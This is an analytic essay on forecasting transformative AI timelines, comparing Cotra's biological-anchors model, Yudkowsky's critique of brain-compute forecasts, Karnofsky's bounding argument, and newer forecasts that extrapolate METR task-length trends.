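By 2022 Cotra had moved her median forecast to 2040, according to Alexander, who suspects it is even earlier now. He puts the current range of opinion at the late 2020s to the 2040s, excluding people who expect present methods to fail.

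### Would a different task have given a better date?

If Cotra had based F on theorem proving and kept everything else, her central date would have been about 2032. That would look impressive today, but she would have reached it by setting F too low, which would have offset her underestimate of algorithmic progress. Threefold annual progress in algorithms adds about 0.36 orders of magnitude per year more than she assumed. A thousandfold cut in F, worth 5.4 orders of magnitude, offsets about 15 years of that difference. Her date would have been roughly right because she happened to be forecasting about that far ahead.

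The same low F would have made her forecasts for shorter horizons worse. With a one-second horizon, it implies that transformative AI was affordable before 2025. Even with the 8.8-hour horizon, keeping the low F and later correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress would have moved the forecast to 2026. It is better to correct only the estimate of algorithmic progress, because Epoch AI has measured that progress, whereas nobody has measured the F of a transformative model.

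An F taken from a current model already includes some of this progress, as with mature chess software, so a forecaster who bases F on a model from 2026 should start counting algorithmic progress in 2026. If training compute falls threefold each year, it falls by a factor of about 700 in six years. Cutting F by a factor of about 40 has the same effect in Cotra's formula, so her 1e16 in 2020 corresponds to about 2.6e14 in 2026. Kimi K3 uses about 100 times less than that, but it isn't transformative.

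Alexander finds that the choice among Cotra's anchors made little difference, because the high and low ones roughly cancel out. Dropping all of them except the brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. He isn't sure whether averaging many anchors worked as it should or whether Cotra was lucky. But all three neural network anchors share the same F, so lowering it moves them all in the same direction, and his finding doesn't show that F is unimportant.

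He also argues that events have ruled out the anchor with a horizon of seconds. METR's tests showed that AI could already do most tasks that take people seconds, was making progress on tasks that take hours, and was close to doing tasks that take a full day. But METR measures how long a task takes a person, which isn't the same as Cotra's H. A model trained on short steps may still be able to do a day's work, so METR's results can't rule out a short H.

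A better test will be possible in 2027, when, at the measured rates, developers will be able to afford 7e30 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. If they train with that much compute and don't get transformative AI, then an F of 1e16 with a one-second horizon was too optimistic, or something other than compute is missing.

### Yudkowsky's objection

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) argues that forecasting AI from brain compute doesn't work, whichever task sets the figure. He makes the case in a series of imaginary conversations, starting with Moravec in 1988. Moravec expected strong AI around 2010, when he thought supercomputers would match his estimate of the brain's computing power, 1e13 operations per second. They reached that speed in 2008, but strong AI did not follow.

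Yudkowsky says the date depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power it takes to build one at each level of knowledge. Moravec could graph the first, but he had no graph of the second and knew almost nothing about the third. Biology provides one data point, the amount of computing power that evolution needed with very different methods.

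Yudkowsky's best-known argument compares computation to electricity. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because we know that chips and neurons use energy in different ways. Yudkowsky argues that they use computation just as differently, and that we overlook this only because we don't know how either would produce intelligence.

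He does expect a skilled designer to need less computation than the brain, for two reasons:

- Neurons are slow. Most fire fewer than 200 times per second, so anything a person perceives at a glance has to take no more than about 100 steps in sequence, with huge numbers of neurons working in parallel. A chip can do a billion steps in sequence. It can imitate parallel work by doing the pieces one after another, but slow parallel parts can't always imitate a long sequence.
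- Biology is inefficient, above all at complicated things it began doing recently. ATP synthase, an enzyme that cells have used for over 1.5 billion years, may be close to 100% efficient in its use of energy. The brain's computation uses about half a million times more energy than the physical minimum.

The second reason resembles the argument about old and recent skills, but the energy figure supports it less well than Yudkowsky suggests. The figure shows that neurons use a lot of energy on each operation, but a brain could waste energy this way and still perform a nearly optimal number of operations. His point about sequence is stronger because it concerns the computation itself.

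The evidence on individual tasks supports part of his objection, because the ratio between brain and machine compute varies too much across tasks for a single figure to convert one into the other. But computation is a better measure than power use, because AI has improved fairly predictably as developers used more computation, and a chip that draws twice the power only because it is inefficient doesn't improve the AI it runs.

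Yudkowsky also expected researchers to reach human-level AI by a new kind of method, which Cotra's smooth rate of algorithmic progress couldn't represent. Alexander sees no such change of method as of early 2026. He still credits Yudkowsky with being right that AI would come sooner than 2050, since either a new method or faster progress with the existing one could bring that about.

### Karnofsky's bounds

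Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, accepts most of the criticisms and uses the anchors anyway. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agrees that developers almost certainly won't build transformative AI by the brute trial and error that Cotra's formula describes, and that compute probably isn't the only obstacle. He contrasts her forecast with a climate model, which tries to include every major influence on the temperature. Her forecast leaves out factors that are sure to matter, so it can't identify the most likely year.

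He thinks it can still show which dates would be surprising. Cotra's projections imply that by 2060, developers could afford to train models ten times the size of a human brain on tasks that take enormous amounts of computation to try even once. They would also have had 40 years to deal with other obstacles. By 2100, they could afford as much computation as all animals in history have performed.

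| By the year | Karnofsky's probability of transformative AI | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About two thirds | One third to 90% |

When the anchor is used to set a latest date for transformative AI, it should be based on the most demanding task that transformative AI might require. If the compute for an F of 1e16 and a one-year horizon becomes affordable in 2060, routes that need less compute become affordable earlier. A low ratio for chess or letter writing can therefore make an earlier date more plausible, but it can't weaken the bound.

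This also explains why Cotra's error affected her median more than the bound. Faster algorithms bring every date forward, which is consistent with a claim that AI will probably arrive by 2060. But Karnofsky also said he would have trouble understanding anyone who gave more than 50% by 2036, and many forecasters now give more than that. The anchors were good evidence for an upper bound on the date but much weaker evidence for a lower bound.

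Even the upper bound holds only if enough compute eventually leads to success. Karnofsky notes that developers might lack the data or training environments for some crucial task. Robotics already looks like an example, so a forecast that includes manual work can be wrong even if its F is right.

### Forecasts from work that AI already does

In 2020 forecasters had little choice but to reason from the brain, because language models did too little paid work for anyone to plot a trend. They now do enough of it to measure, so recent forecasts often start from that work.

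METR's measure is the most widely used. METR rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person and finds the length at which AI systems start to fail. Forecasters then extrapolate to a length they think matters. According to Alexander, the AI Futures team guessed that AI would begin to seriously speed up its own development once it could handle tasks of a few weeks to a few months.

Suppose AI can do tasks of eight working hours and the threshold is between three weeks and three months, or about 120 to 500 working hours. Task length must then double four to six times, which takes two to three years if it doubles every six months and four to six years if it doubles every year. This calculation needs no estimate of F, H or the brain. Its uncertainty is also much smaller than in Cotra's model, where the anchors span 17 orders of magnitude.

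These forecasts depend on the choice of tasks. Software suits METR's method because a computer can check the result, but progress in software may be a poor guide to progress in work that depends on other people or on physical objects. Alexander warns that the threshold for real work could correspond to a quite different number on METR's graph. The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work, but neither it nor METR's measure covers physical work such as plumbing. Testing also gets harder as AI improves, because it requires longer tasks, which somebody has to write and pay people to do for comparison.

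The brain anchor remains useful for tasks that machines can't yet do at all. Their scores stay near zero, so there is no trend to extrapolate, but a forecaster can still check whether they have used as much computation as a brain. If they have used much less, more compute is a plausible remedy, but if they have used as much, as the shirt-folding robot did, it makes more sense to look for missing data or better hands.

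F also determines how many copies of a model a developer can run after training it, which a forecast of the training date does not cover. A data centre that could do Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP in 100 days performs about 6e19 FLOP/s. It could run about 6,000 human-speed copies of a model with an F of 1e16, or 6 million copies of one with an F of 1e13. Six million copies would add a workforce the size of a small country's, and could affect economic growth much sooner than 6,000, which is about as many workers as one large company employs.
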